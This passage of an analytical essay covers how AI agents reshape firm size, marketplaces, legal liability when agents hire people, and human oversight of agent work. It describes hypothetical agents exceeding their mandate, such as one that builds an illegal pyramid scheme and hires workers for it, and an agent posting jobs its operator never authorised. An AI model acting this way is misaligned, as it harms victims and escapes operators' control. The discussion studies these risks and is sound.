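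They add that a large firm need not have market power, and that market power need not harm consumers. They also say that developers cannot be sure what their agents are optimising for, which is a reason for doubt. A firm that can't rely on its agents has to keep monitoring them, and that cost may grow with the firm.

### The case for smaller firms

In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) expect many firms to shrink. Their "headless firm" takes a customer's request and passes the work to outside specialist agents through a shared technical standard. They founded a company that builds infrastructure for such firms, so they have a commercial interest in the prediction.

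The standard matters because the number of connections between pairs of suppliers grows as fast as the number between pairs of agents in a team. Connecting every pair among a hundred suppliers would take 4,950 connections. If each supplier instead connected once to a common standard, such as the Model Context Protocol that RentAHuman uses, they would need only a hundred.

What remains is the cost of checking. For a task that involves *k* suppliers, Klein and Wieczorek write it as

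*b* × *k*^γ + *d* × *q* × *k*².

The first term is the cost of testing each supplier's part separately. If the firm can reuse its tests, γ is below 1 and this cost rises more slowly than the number of suppliers. The second term is the cost of checking that the parts fit together, where *q* is the share of suppliers whose parts must do so. The constants *b* and *d* set the price of each kind of check.

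Suppose *b* and *d* are both $1 and γ is 0.5. Checking the work of 16 suppliers costs $4 if their parts are independent, but $132 if half the suppliers have to agree with one another. The headless firm therefore suits research or marketing, where a client can review and replace each piece. Klein and Wieczorek don't expect it to work for bank ledgers or safety-critical control systems.

They assume that γ is below 1 and have not tested the theory on firm-size data. They offer two predictions that researchers could test with companies' records. Adding a supplier should take about the same work however many a company already has, and the coordination cost per task should stay stable as the number of suppliers grows. So far their only evidence is anecdotal, such as how quickly developers can connect a new tool through the Model Context Protocol.

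*Going Headless?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to companies that sell complete AI products for fields such as law or accounting. Customers used to buy the complete product because combining separate parts was too much trouble. Once an agent can easily combine the parts, customers will pay a premium only for those that remain hard to combine.

### The assumption that separates them

The two sides disagree about how long a firm's knowledge stays useful. Klein and Wieczorek accept that better monitoring favours large firms where methods are stable, and expect consolidation in logistics, manufacturing and routine transactions. But they argue that in medicine, law and software, a large firm can't update all its internal tools as cheaply as outside specialists, who spread the expense over many clients. Hadfield and Koh's feedback loop, by contrast, works only if a firm can keep improving its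 agents and copy each improvement to all of them.

Suppose it costs $200,000 a year to follow changes in the building rules. A specialist could cover this by charging 400 clients $500 each, and a national roofing firm with 400 branches would spend the same amount per branch. Rapid change is therefore a reason to share the expense widely, whether among a supplier's clients or a firm's branches. Which arrangement prevails depends on whether a single firm's agents can keep up with many fields at once, and on how much clients must spend to check an outsider's work.

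Whether firms become smaller also depends on how one measures size. A company with ten employees and 10,000 copies of an AI agent is small by headcount but may be large by output. Klein and Wieczorek give the example of WhatsApp, which had about 55 employees and more than 450 million users when Facebook bought it in 2014. They also predict a few very large companies that connect customers to the many small suppliers. If such a company controlled identity checks, ratings and prices, it could charge the small firms heavily for access to customers.

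### A simulated market for agents

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* studies the effect of ratings using AI-Work, a simulated freelance website where all the workers are software. In the main comparison, eight language models and two simple programs competed for 16 jobs in each of 100 rounds. Each round, an agent could either bid for up to five jobs or train, which improved its skill at one type of task but earned nothing.

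Clients couldn't see an agent's skill. They saw its price and a public rating between 0 and 1, based mostly on recent performance. The platform ranked the bids by

rating^0.6 × (budget ÷ price)^0.4,

with a little random variation, and no agent could take more than three jobs in a round. The agents didn't carry out the jobs. The software generated a quality score from the winner's hidden skill and used it to update the rating.

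GPT-OSS-120B won the largest share of the market, 15.0%, by bidding low. Its winning bids averaged 55% of the client's budget. GPT-5 followed with 14.2%, the two simple programs had 7.1% and 5.2%, and Llama 4 Maverick had 3.7%. GPT-5 agents that were told to assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan ahead averaged 14.3% of their market, while those with a standard prompt averaged 9.7%. An operator who writes better instructions can therefore earn more than a competitor who runs the same model.

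The models are old, but the effects of the market's rules are more likely to last. When the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut one another. Across several versions of the simulation, winning bids late in the run averaged 61% of the budget, compared with 71% when prices stayed secret. Paying for quality instead of paying a flat fee raised the benefit to clients from 0.31 to 0.66 on the simulation's own scale.

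The researchers measured concentration in separate runs with 100 agents that acted at random. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone receives the same amount and close to 1 when one participant receives nearly everything. The coefficient was 0.70 when all jobs needed the same skill and 0.24 when there were 64 skills, because different agents could then lead in different niches. To represent copying, the researchers also raised the number of jobs an agent could do at once from one to eight. Concentration rose sharply when there were few types of job and much less when there were many.

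### Could one copied agent take the whole market?

The paper argues in an appendix that agents' ability to copy themselves could let a few of them dominate a market. Suppose one human inspector has the best rating in town. She can make only four visits a day, so other customers have to try somebody else, and newcomers get a chance to earn ratings. An agent with the best rating can start a new copy for every customer, so newcomers get no work and can't build a rating. The paper compares this with the software industry, where cheap copying has let a few companies dominate many markets, unlike in cars or furniture.

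The scoring formula would make it hard for newcomers to catch up. If an agent rated 0.9 asks for $10, a newcomer rated 0.5 has to ask for $4.14 to get the same score. If the computing for the job costs $5, the newcomer loses money on every job until its rating improves. A rich owner could afford these losses for a while, but a small operator might not be able to.

The simulation didn't test this argument. In the runs with language models, the limit of three jobs per agent made a monopoly nearly impossible, and the runs that produced strong concentration used agents that acted at random. AI-Work can show that, under these rules, copying increases concentration and a variety of jobs reduces it, but not how large either effect would be on a real website, because it has no human workers, computing costs or disputes over bad work. Its researchers warn against treating the results as forecasts.

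A lead might not last, because a rating is tied to one agent while much of that agent's skill comes from the model it runs on. A second operator who runs the same model with equally good instructions can offer the same quality at a lower price, which would erode the lead if clients found out. Clients who can easily check quality don't need ratings, and the paper predicts that agents in such a market would compete mainly on price.

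The paper suggests that the website could also give agents with lower ratings a better chance of being matched with jobs, although some clients would then get a less proven agent. Hadfield and Koh mention research in which erasing old records stops clients from concentrating on a few agents with long, favourable histories.

### Where one dollar goes

Suppose a customer pays an operator $1 for a job in which copies of an AI agent do the desk work and a hired person makes a visit. The operator pays 60 cents to a marketplace, which keeps 10 and passes 50 to the worker. The operator also pays 20 cents to the model's developer, which keeps 8 and spends 12 on rented computers. The cloud company that rents them out keeps 7 of those 12 cents and spends 5 on chips. The operator has 20 cents left for checking the work, other costs and profit.

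These figures are illustrative, as are the three variations in the table. Each variation keeps the customer's price at $1.

| Recipient | Starting case | Open-weight models compete | Computing power is scarce | One marketplace dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired worker | 50¢ | 50¢ | 50¢ | 42¢ |
| Marketplace | 10¢ | 10¢ | 10¢ | 25¢ |
| Operator | 20¢ | 26¢ | 8¢ | 13¢ |
| Model developer | 8¢ | 2¢ | 2¢ | 8¢ |
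| Cloud owner | 7¢ | 7¢ | 12¢ | 7¢ |
| Chip maker | 5¢ | 5¢ | 18¢ | 5¢ |

The amounts are revenue, so they also cover costs such as electricity and engineers' wages. One company may collect several of the shares, for example by owning both the model and the cloud. If copies learn to do the whole job, the worker and the marketplace lose their 60 cents. The operator may keep that money, or competition may lower the price to 40 cents and give most of it to customers.

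### What shifts the shares

Open-weight models weaken the developer's position, because an operator can switch to a free model that is only months behind the best. Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to have less pricing power than human intermediaries, because agents are cheap to copy. In the table, the operator keeps the 6 cents that the developer loses, but if operators also compete, the customer's price falls to 94 cents.

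Scarce computing power, by contrast, raises prices. Shahidi and colleagues point out that if more computing produces better results, agents may cost more when more is at stake, as in a large negotiation. The extra money goes to whoever owns the scarce resource, who need not be a chip maker. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) describes electricity, grid connections and cooling as limits on what agents can do, so power companies may receive some of the money.

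A marketplace gains when customers and workers have no alternative. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that customers bring from agents that a platform supplies. The platform's agent may work better on that site, but it can steer customers towards options that benefit the platform and make it harder for them to leave. Klein and Wieczorek predict unusually high pay at small firms that use many agents, unless platforms and model developers take the gains through fees.

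Firms can also charge for taking responsibility for mistakes. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) notes that one organisation may perform a task while another holds the evidence needed to account for it. Klein and Wieczorek expect some mid-sized firms to survive as "trust boutiques", which sell accountability for work that agents do.

Taxes can change both the size of firms and who receives the income. Coase observed that a sales tax applies to work that one firm buys from another but not to the same work done inside a firm, so it makes firms larger. Taxes on wages similarly favour copies over people. If a firm will pay at most $16 in total for an hour of a person's work, a 20% payroll tax leaves the worker with $13.33 but doesn't change what the firm pays to run a copy.

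### Ways to spread the income

A government could set a minimum payment per task that also covers the time workers spend on applications. This would help people who do work that copies can't. Where copies can do the work, a minimum above the wage ceiling would end the hiring of people. If workers respond to prices as the agents in AI-Work did, marketplaces could raise pay more gently by keeping bids secret, but clients would pay more.

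Governments could also make it easier to leave a dominant marketplace, for example by letting workers and operators take their ratings elsewhere. In the table, this might return the marketplace's extra 15 cents to the worker and the operator. Workers would gain little if thousands of applicants still competed for each job. Marketplaces would also have to agree on what a rating means.

A more direct approach is to tax computing or AI companies' profits and give the money to everyone as a regular cash payment, often called a basic income. Supporters argue that a guaranteed income lets people refuse bad offers. Critics object to the cost and say the payments might discourage work. A 10% tax on the operator's 20-cent model bill would raise 2 cents per dollar spent. Paying 100 million adults $1,000 a year would cost $100 billion, which would require $5 trillion of such spending every year, roughly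 the size of Germany's economy.

A tax on computing would also raise the price of useful work, and companies could move their data centres abroad. A profits tax avoids charging companies that make no profit, but multinational companies can report their profits in countries with low taxes.

AI companies could instead promise to give away part of any extremely large profits, an arrangement called a windfall clause. Companies may agree to this easily while such profits are still hypothetical. But if competition from open-weight models leaves developers with 2 cents of each dollar while chip makers receive 18, a clause that covers only developers would raise little money.

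A public fund could own shares in companies at every stage of the chain, so that it would not have to guess which ones will gain. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Owning shares this way would fit Hanson's result that people who own a steady share of the capital can become richer while wages fall. But the government first has to find the money to buy the shares, and their price may already include the expected profits. The government may also hesitate to regulate companies whose dividends it distributes. For a country with no large AI companies, a fund has a clear advantage over a profits tax because it can buy shares in foreign companies whose profits the country has little power to tax.

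## Who is responsible in law when an AI agent hires someone?

An AI agent can't have a legal duty to pay the worker it hires. Only a legal person can own money, make a contract or be sued, and the law gives this status to humans and to organisations such as companies, but not to AI systems. When an agent hires a photographer, the photographer's contract must therefore be with a human or an organisation. JURIST names three candidates: the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, and the marketplace.

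### How software makes a contract for its operator

The operator is usually considered responsible, under rules older than AI agents. In the United States, the E-SIGN Act of 2000 stops courts from rejecting a contract merely because "electronic agents" helped to make it. The Act's definition (reprinted by OpenJurist) covers any program that acts without a person reviewing the action at the time. That includes both simple ordering systems and Luna, the agent that runs Andon Market.

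Nearly every state has also adopted a uniform law on electronic transactions. Under West Virginia's version, *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*, a person can form a contract with a program by choosing to do something she knows will make the program complete the deal. Uploading photographs to trigger a payment seems to qualify.

The E-SIGN Act requires only that the program's action be "legally attributable to the person to be bound". TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, points out that the Act does not define what makes an action attributable.

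The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) offers a fuller rule in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that has no force until a country enacts it. The parties can agree in advance who an automated system's action legally belongs to, for example by accepting a marketplace's terms. Otherwise it belongs to the person who uses the system to take that action. To identify that person, a court might consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person need not know about each step, so the baker, who gave her agent $100 and asked for a plan, would owe the photographer $25 even if she never saw the posting.

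### Mistakes, and jobs that nobody ordered

Under the model law, an operator can't escape a contract merely because the agent did something unexpected. An optional article makes an exception if the operator could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew or should have known this.

An operator is bound by its agent's mistaken offer unless any sensible worker would recognise the mistake. Suppose the baker's agent misplaces a decimal point and offers $2,500 for the six photographs instead of $25. The photographer can't insist on $2,500, because no sensible photographer would think the baker meant it. But if the agent offers $40 when the baker had set a limit of $25, the baker owes $40, because the photographer has no way of knowing about the limit.

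The law is less clear when an agent hires someone for a job its operator never wanted. When a human employee does this, courts ask whether the employer made the employee appear to have authority. That test is hard to apply on a marketplace, where a worker usually sees only the listing. UNCITRAL's rule avoids this problem because it depends on who used the system, but who used the system can also be unclear. For example, the "Cursor Agent" account on RentAHuman may have posted its jobs without the knowledge of the programmer running it. The programmer deployed the agent and would have benefited from the work, but was using it to write code rather than to hire people, so a court could rule either way. The best argument for making the programmer pay is that the programmer, unlike the worker, could have kept the agent away from the marketplace.

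An operator who pays for an agent's mistake may try to recover the money from the agent's supplier. UNCITRAL leaves this to other law and to the contract between them. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted standard terms for businesses that contract through automated systems, in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The European Law Institute had not approved the draft when they circulated it in May. A person who accepts a $25 errand is also rarely able to negotiate terms.

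### When nobody can find the operator

A right to payment is hard to enforce when the worker doesn't know who owes the money, and workers on RentAHuman can't see who is behind a posting. The marketplace or a payment company may know who funded the account, but the worker needs their cooperation or a court order to find out. In California, filing a small claim costs at least $30, more than RentAHuman's median offer of $25.

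For most workers, money in escrow is more useful than a right to sue. Escrow doesn't help those who complete the task while applying, though, and they may not have a contract either. If a posting promises $1 to anyone who follows an account, following it can count as accepting the offer, but if the posting only invites applications, there may be nothing to enforce.

### Who is the employer?

Andon Market is the simple case because Andon Labs formally employs the shop's staff. The company owes their wages even when Luna, the shop's AI manager, gets the schedule wrong. If Luna approves a week's holiday and later fails to account for it, the worker can hold the company to that approval as if a human manager had given it, subject to the usual rules on a manager's authority.

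The dismissal in August was also legally the company's act, because its staff reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried it out. California, like most US states, generally lets a private employer dismiss someone without a reason or a hearing. Discrimination is one exception, and an employer couldn't defend a discriminatory dismissal by saying an agent had recommended it.

Employers who let agents apply their rules may have trouble proving what the rules were. *Redrawing the AI Map* uses the term "rule debt" for the work that builds up when a company's rules move from its official systems into informal instructions to an agent. Such instructions may have no owner, version history or test record, but the company remains responsible for the agent's decisions. If a former employee of Andon Market claimed that Luna had excused the late arrivals, Andon Labs would need Luna's messages to answer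 the claim.

Responsibility is hardest to settle when a job is posted anonymously, because it is unclear whether the worker is an employee. Employees have rights such as a minimum wage, while contractors mostly have only the rights in their contract. Courts disagree even about Uber drivers, according to JURIST. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court classed them as "workers", an intermediate category with a right to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled their fares and routes. An Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026.

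JURIST argues that agents strengthen the case for employment because they specify tasks so exactly. This is only partly convincing, because a client can specify a result exactly without controlling the person who produces it. The photographer, for example, receives a list of six pictures but can decline the job or work for someone else the same morning. One $25 errand would probably count as self-employment in most countries. Somebody who works forty hours a week for one agent, which sets the hours and checks every step, would have a much stronger claim to employee status.

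| Duty | Staff at Andon Market | Someone who answers an anonymous posting |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Andon Labs owes wages, and at least the legal minimum | The operator owes the listed price, if the worker can prove a contract and find the operator |
| Safety | Andon Labs must keep the shop safe and insure staff against injury | The operator owes ordinary care, and the worker usually arranges any insurance |
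| Ending the work | Andon Labs decides, usually with no duty to hold a hearing | The client can stop hiring the worker, and the marketplace can close the account under its terms |

### Europe's rules for platforms

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, places the main duties on the marketplace instead of the client. If the facts suggest that a marketplace directs and controls a worker, the law presumes that it employs the worker unless the marketplace proves otherwise. The presumption doesn't automatically apply in tax, social security or criminal cases.

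Several of the Directive's other rules also protect the self-employed:

- Only a human may decide to suspend a worker or close an account.
- The marketplace has to explain decisions that software made or supported, and name a contact person with the authority to discuss them.
- It has to give written reasons when it suspends someone or refuses to pay for work.
- Workers can take their ratings to another marketplace.

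These rights do not amount to a hearing, because the worker may get the explanation only after the decision. Marketplaces also have safety duties towards workers who count as employees. They may not use automated systems in a way that puts undue pressure on workers, according to EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work.

It is uncertain whether the Directive covers RentAHuman. It applies to services that organise paid work by individuals and involve automated monitoring or decisions. A court would have to decide whether listing jobs and holding the money counts as organising the work, and whether the client's agent, which picks the worker and judges the photographs, is part of the service. For the Directive to apply, the worker must also have a contract with the site or an intermediary, not just with the client.

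The Directive doesn't cover an ordinary business with an AI manager. The baristas at the Stockholm café that the AI agent Mona managed, for example, don't work through a marketplace, so the Directive's rule that a human must decide on suspensions wouldn't protect them. They would have to rely on Swedish employment law and on the EU's general data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects.

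### After the December deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. According to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, while Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met some of the Directive's requirements. *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) describes a Czech bill that would require marketplaces to register with the labour inspectorate, with key provisions planned for January 2027.

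Other countries are further behind. Eight, including Germany and Denmark, had published no draft law, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions also fear some governments will weaken existing protections. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (*EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

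The delay matters because a worker generally can't enforce an EU directive against a private company until it has been written into national law. Courts should interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can, and the EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that are late. It fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over a directive on whistle-blowers. Regulators can also penalise companies for some automated decisions under existing law. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for removing drivers through automated systems.

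Subcontracting could weaken the new rules. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) describes it as a structural problem in German food delivery and supports a proposal from the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, to make delivery platforms employ their workers directly. The Directive is more flexible. It requires equal protection for people who work through an intermediary, and suggests that countries could let workers claim what they are owed from either the platform or the intermediary. The same problem would arise if an agent hired a staffing firm and the firm hired the photographer.

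### American bills on automated management

American lawmakers have proposed similar limits on dismissal by software, with less success. In 2025 California's legislature passed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. A bill with a similar name, introduced in Congress in 2023, also did not become law. A law like the California bill would have required Andon Labs to involve a human in the dismissal, which it did voluntarily.

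Illinois took a narrower approach. Since January 2026, employers there have had to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, discipline and dismissal, and may not use it in a way that discriminates. Workers would know that an agent was involved, but the law wouldn't guarantee that a human made the decision.

Some evidence suggests that a human review would help. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, which Simet and Bacciarelli cite, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their accounts at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. A review before deactivation might have spared some of them the lost income.

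### When the errand is part of a crime

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind as well as a harmful act. *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a 2026 paper by the legal researcher Joshua Krook, applies this principle to agents that hire people, mainly under UK law. An agent has no mind in the legal sense, so prosecutors have to look at the operator, the worker and the developer.

JURIST gives a realistic example in which someone tells an agent to find out everything about a person's daily routine. The agent pays one stranger to note when the person leaves a building, another to photograph an address the person visits, and a third to record which car is parked outside. Each worker sees only one harmless-looking errand.

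Who is guilty depends on what the operator intended and what the worker knew:

| | The worker knows about the crime | The worker does not know |
|---|---|---|
| The operator intends it | Both can be guilty | The operator is guilty |
| The operator does not intend it | The worker can be guilty | Probably nobody, if the offence requires intent or knowledge |

When only the operator knows about the crime, English law treats the worker as an "innocent agent", someone whom another person uses to commit a crime. Krook cites an old case in which a man called Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She didn't know about the poison and passed the apple to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but didn't convict his wife. The three strangers in JURIST's example are in the wife's position.

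Workers lose this protection if they know the essential facts of the crime. Deliberately avoiding the truth may count as knowledge, so a driver who suspects a robbery and chooses not to ask could also lose the protection.

The paper describes a crime the operator didn't intend. A user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, which pays early members from the fees of later ones. The agent hires people to register a company and organise meetings. The user is shocked to discover this. If the offence requires intent, the user isn't guilty. Nobody can prosecute the agent, but a hired organiser who understands the scheme can be guilty.

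The paper is less reliable on cases where an operator intends one crime and a worse one results. It says the operator is guilty of the worse crime if they foresaw it as a possible outcome, relying on a 1985 decision. The UK Supreme Court rejected that test in *R v Jogee* in 2016, and foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer intent.

If neither the user nor the organisers knew that the scheme was illegal, there may be nobody to convict, even if the scheme has victims. If an operator hides behind a false identity, the worker may be the only human the police can identify, and the paper warns that the police would then have a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible.

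### How wide is the gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm caused by machines whose behaviour their makers can't predict. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that hiring people through AI agents widens the gap. It examines the liability of four parties (the user, the agent, the developer and the worker) in each of five scenarios, and finds no liability in 9 of the 20 outcomes.

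That count makes the problem look bigger than it is. Five of the nine are the AI agent itself, and being unable to convict it is no more a problem than being unable to convict a getaway car. In the other four, another party may still be guilty. The count also doesn't show how often each scenario would occur.

One reply is that negligence law already fills much of the gap. A victim who sues for negligence doesn't have to prove intent, only that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it and so caused foreseeable harm. The paper objects that operators can't foresee what an autonomous agent will do, but courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the exact sequence of events was. Someone who gives an agent a bank card and tells it to make lots of money can foresee that it might cheat people. The paper accepts that negligence will cover more cases as the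 risks become common knowledge.

Some lawyers express carelessness as a formula. If *P* is the probability of harm, *L* the size of the loss and *B* the burden of preventing it, leaving out a precaution is negligent when

*P* × *L* > *B*.

Suppose an unsupervised agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100,000 loss, which a human check of every job posting would prevent. The expected loss is $1,000 a year. An operator who skips the check to save $300 a year is careless, but one who skips it to save $3,000 may not be. Developers could argue that the enormous benefits of AI should also count in their favour, but the paper rejects this argument.

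The other part of the reply is product liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness. The victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. A new EU directive makes clear that software counts as a product, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses like those of the pyramid scheme's victims. It also excludes free, open-source software supplied non-commercially, which could leave out some open-weight models. A developer may also argue that a user who bypassed the safeguards caused the harm. Under the paper's proposal, this defence would be available only when the user's method was sophisticated.

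Negligence and product liability can compensate many victims, but they rarely lead to punishment. They offer little help with some financial losses, and none when victims can't find a defendant who can pay. Whether the lack of punishment is a fault in the law depends on what punishment is for. Krook argues that without liability there is no deterrent. Others would say that a person who took reasonable care and intended no harm doesn't deserve a conviction, and that having to pay compensation is enough of a deterrent.

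### Should the agent be a legal person?

Some scholars would fill the gap by making AI agents legal persons. Companies have no minds either, yet they can own property, sign contracts and pay fines. In 1986, as JURIST recounts, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company that replaced its workers and managers with machines and then bought back all its shares, and he argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this. An agent might therefore gain much of what legal personhood offers by running an ordinary company.

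*The AI Criminal Mastermind* discusses, among other proposals, an "Algorithmic Corporation", which would group an owner's agents into one body that could make contracts and pay fines. A hired worker would then know whom to sue, but could recover only what the corporation could pay. If it had $200 and owed 50 workers $25 each, each worker would get $4. If the law treated the corporation as the only debtor, the owner could keep the work and pay nothing more. Making the corporation a legal person would protect workers only if the law also required enough capital or insurance to cover such debts.

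Punishing the agent makes even less sense. If a court bans one session, the user can open another. If it bans the whole model, it also stops every copy that did nothing wrong.

The main alternative is strict operator liability, under which operators pay for the harm their agents cause even if they were careful. The paper compares agents to animals under the UK's Animals Act 1971, but raises the concern that an owner would first have to know that the agent was dangerous. The Act requires such knowledge only for species that are not usually dangerous, so a tiger's keeper is liable for the harm it does, however gentle it seemed. Lawmakers could classify agents that can spend money as dangerous in the same way.

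Strict liability puts the cost of harm on the person who chose the agent's task, set its budget and expected to gain. Victims wouldn't have to work out why a model acted as it did. But the agent's user could face a large bill for something they had no realistic way to prevent. They could buy insurance, if affordable cover is available, or stop using the agent.

The paper goes further and proposes strict criminal liability for both users and hired workers where a risk is common knowledge. This seems too harsh for workers, who know the least about the plan and may earn only a few dollars from it. A duty to refuse obviously suspicious jobs, such as receiving a huge transfer from a stranger, would be fairer.

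For hiring, strict civil liability looks better than legal personhood for the agent, because it gives the worker a claim against someone who controlled the agent and may have money. That claim fails if the operator is anonymous, and the worker's best chance may then be a claim against the marketplace that let an anonymous client post the job.

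## Can people oversee work passed down through copies and hired workers?

Operators who have to pay for their agents' mistakes have a reason to check the agents' work, but they may not have the time. At two minutes a page, the baker would need almost 17 hours to read 500 pages of reports from a thousand subagents, and those reports would only summarize the work.

### Two costs that move apart

Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that people's capacity to check results will become the scarcest input in an economy full of agents. They compare two costs for each task. The cost to automate is what a firm pays to have an agent do the task, and it falls as computing and knowledge grow. The cost to verify is what a firm pays for a person to establish that the result is right. They write it as

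*w* × *t* / *S*,

where *w* is an expert's wage, *t* is the time before a mistake would come to light, and *S* is the expert's experience. Experience lowers the cost because a seasoned surveyor can spot a doubtful report without waiting for the roof to leak.

A firm uses an agent when the agent costs less than a person. It checks the result when the check costs less than the firm is willing to spend on safety. These two decisions sort tasks into four groups:

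| | A check is affordable | A check costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **An agent is cheaper** | Checked automation, such as code that tests can cover | Unchecked automation, such as a ten-year business plan |
| **A person is cheaper** | Skilled manual work, such as mending a roof | Judgement that is hard to automate or to check |

The danger is work that agents do and nobody checks. Suppose agents can cheaply do 70% of all tasks and people can afford to check 50%. The paper calls the difference of 20 percentage points the measurability gap. The share of work that goes unchecked can be larger than this gap, because people can afford to check some tasks that agents can't do cheaply. If only 40% of tasks are both cheap to automate and affordable to check, agents do 30% of all tasks (70% minus 40%) with nobody checking.

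Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen, because firms can buy more computing but people gain experience only through practice. Agents also take over the routine work that beginners learn from. If trainees spend 40% of their time on routine work and 10% on exercises, and agents take over three quarters of the routine work, time spent learning falls from 50% to 20%. In the paper's model, experience eventually falls in proportion, which makes checking 2.5 times as expensive. The paper cites research that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That fits the prediction, though it doesn't show that there will be too few experts later.

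### Why a firm might skip a worthwhile check

The roof firm pays $6 extra to check each report that a copy writes. Suppose one unchecked report in fifty misses a fault that costs the homeowner $1,000, and the check would catch it. Each check then prevents an average loss of $20, so it is well worth $6.

But the leak may appear two years later. If only one homeowner in five traces it to the report and makes the firm pay, skipping the check saves the firm $6 per report and costs it an average of $4 in claims. The firm gains $2, and homeowners bear the other $16 in losses. Customers won't pay more for a checked report if they can't tell it from an unchecked one, so a firm that does the checks may also lose business to one that skips them.

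In this example, the firm would make the check if it had to pay more than 30% of the loss. Work is therefore most likely to go unchecked where mistakes surface late, affect many people slightly or are hard to trace to anyone.

### Does everything need checking?

The argument rests on a theoretical model whose formula for the cost of checking gives strange results when errors take a long time to surface. Suppose the expert earns $60 an hour, experience is set at 1, and a bad roof report comes to light after six months. The formula then puts the cost of verifying the report at $262,800. Catalini and colleagues count the whole period because somebody is answerable for the result throughout. But the firm could send a second inspector for about $40 and insure against the faults that the inspector misses.

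Firms can also check a sample. If the roof firm picks 59 reports at random and an expert finds no fault in any of them, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its reports are faulty. This holds whether it produced a thousand reports or a million, so the cost of the check doesn't grow with the volume of work. Copies make sampling easier in one way, because a mistake they all make will turn up quickly.

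Checking a random sample of reports works badly for rare disasters. To be 95% confident that fewer than one report in 10,000 is faulty, an expert would have to read about 30,000 without finding a fault. Sampling also can't undo the damage done by a faulty report that wasn't in the sample, which matters little for a typing error but a great deal for an irreversible payment.

Some results are easy to check even when they were hard to produce. Lean can check a proof that took thousands of agents days to find, and Catalini and colleagues accept that people can safely use such results without understanding how an agent reached them. The bottleneck therefore affects work that requires judgement more than work that can be checked this way.

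### What happened to code review

The best field evidence comes from programming, because many companies have another developer review each proposed change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year.

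The company came close to doubling output per developer after ten months. It had also grown, so the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times the level of early 2025. The number of reviewers had risen only 1.5 times. The way the company reviewed code changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
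| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Careful human review increased, even though its share of pull requests fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. If the shares in the table apply to those dates, people commented on about 39 of the first 100 and about 65 of the later 310, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

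Quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality when people stop reading everything. But developers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem, so the share of undone changes is a poor measure of security holes or of code that nobody at the company understands any more. The researchers make the same reservation about quality, and they studied only one company, which was unusually well equipped for AI.

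Developers disagree about how much human review to keep. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the growing volume of code can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews, but also that developers find AI review helpful for quality and speed. It quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Other developers insist that a person must remain accountable for every change.

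### Copies as reviewers

Adding automated reviewers catches more of a writer's errors only if the reviewers don't all miss the same ones. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of errors. If three reviewers miss errors independently, the chance that all three miss a given error is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three miss the same errors, together they still miss 10%, and a fourth reviewer that misses those errors too would not help.

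Most teams of reviewers fall between these cases. In the table, each reviewer alone misses 10% of faults. Some of those faults are in a blind spot that all the reviewers share, and each reviewer misses the rest independently.

| Faults in the shared blind spot | Missed by one reviewer | Missed by all of three | Missed by all of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.1% | Almost none |
| 1% | 10% | 1.1% | 1% |
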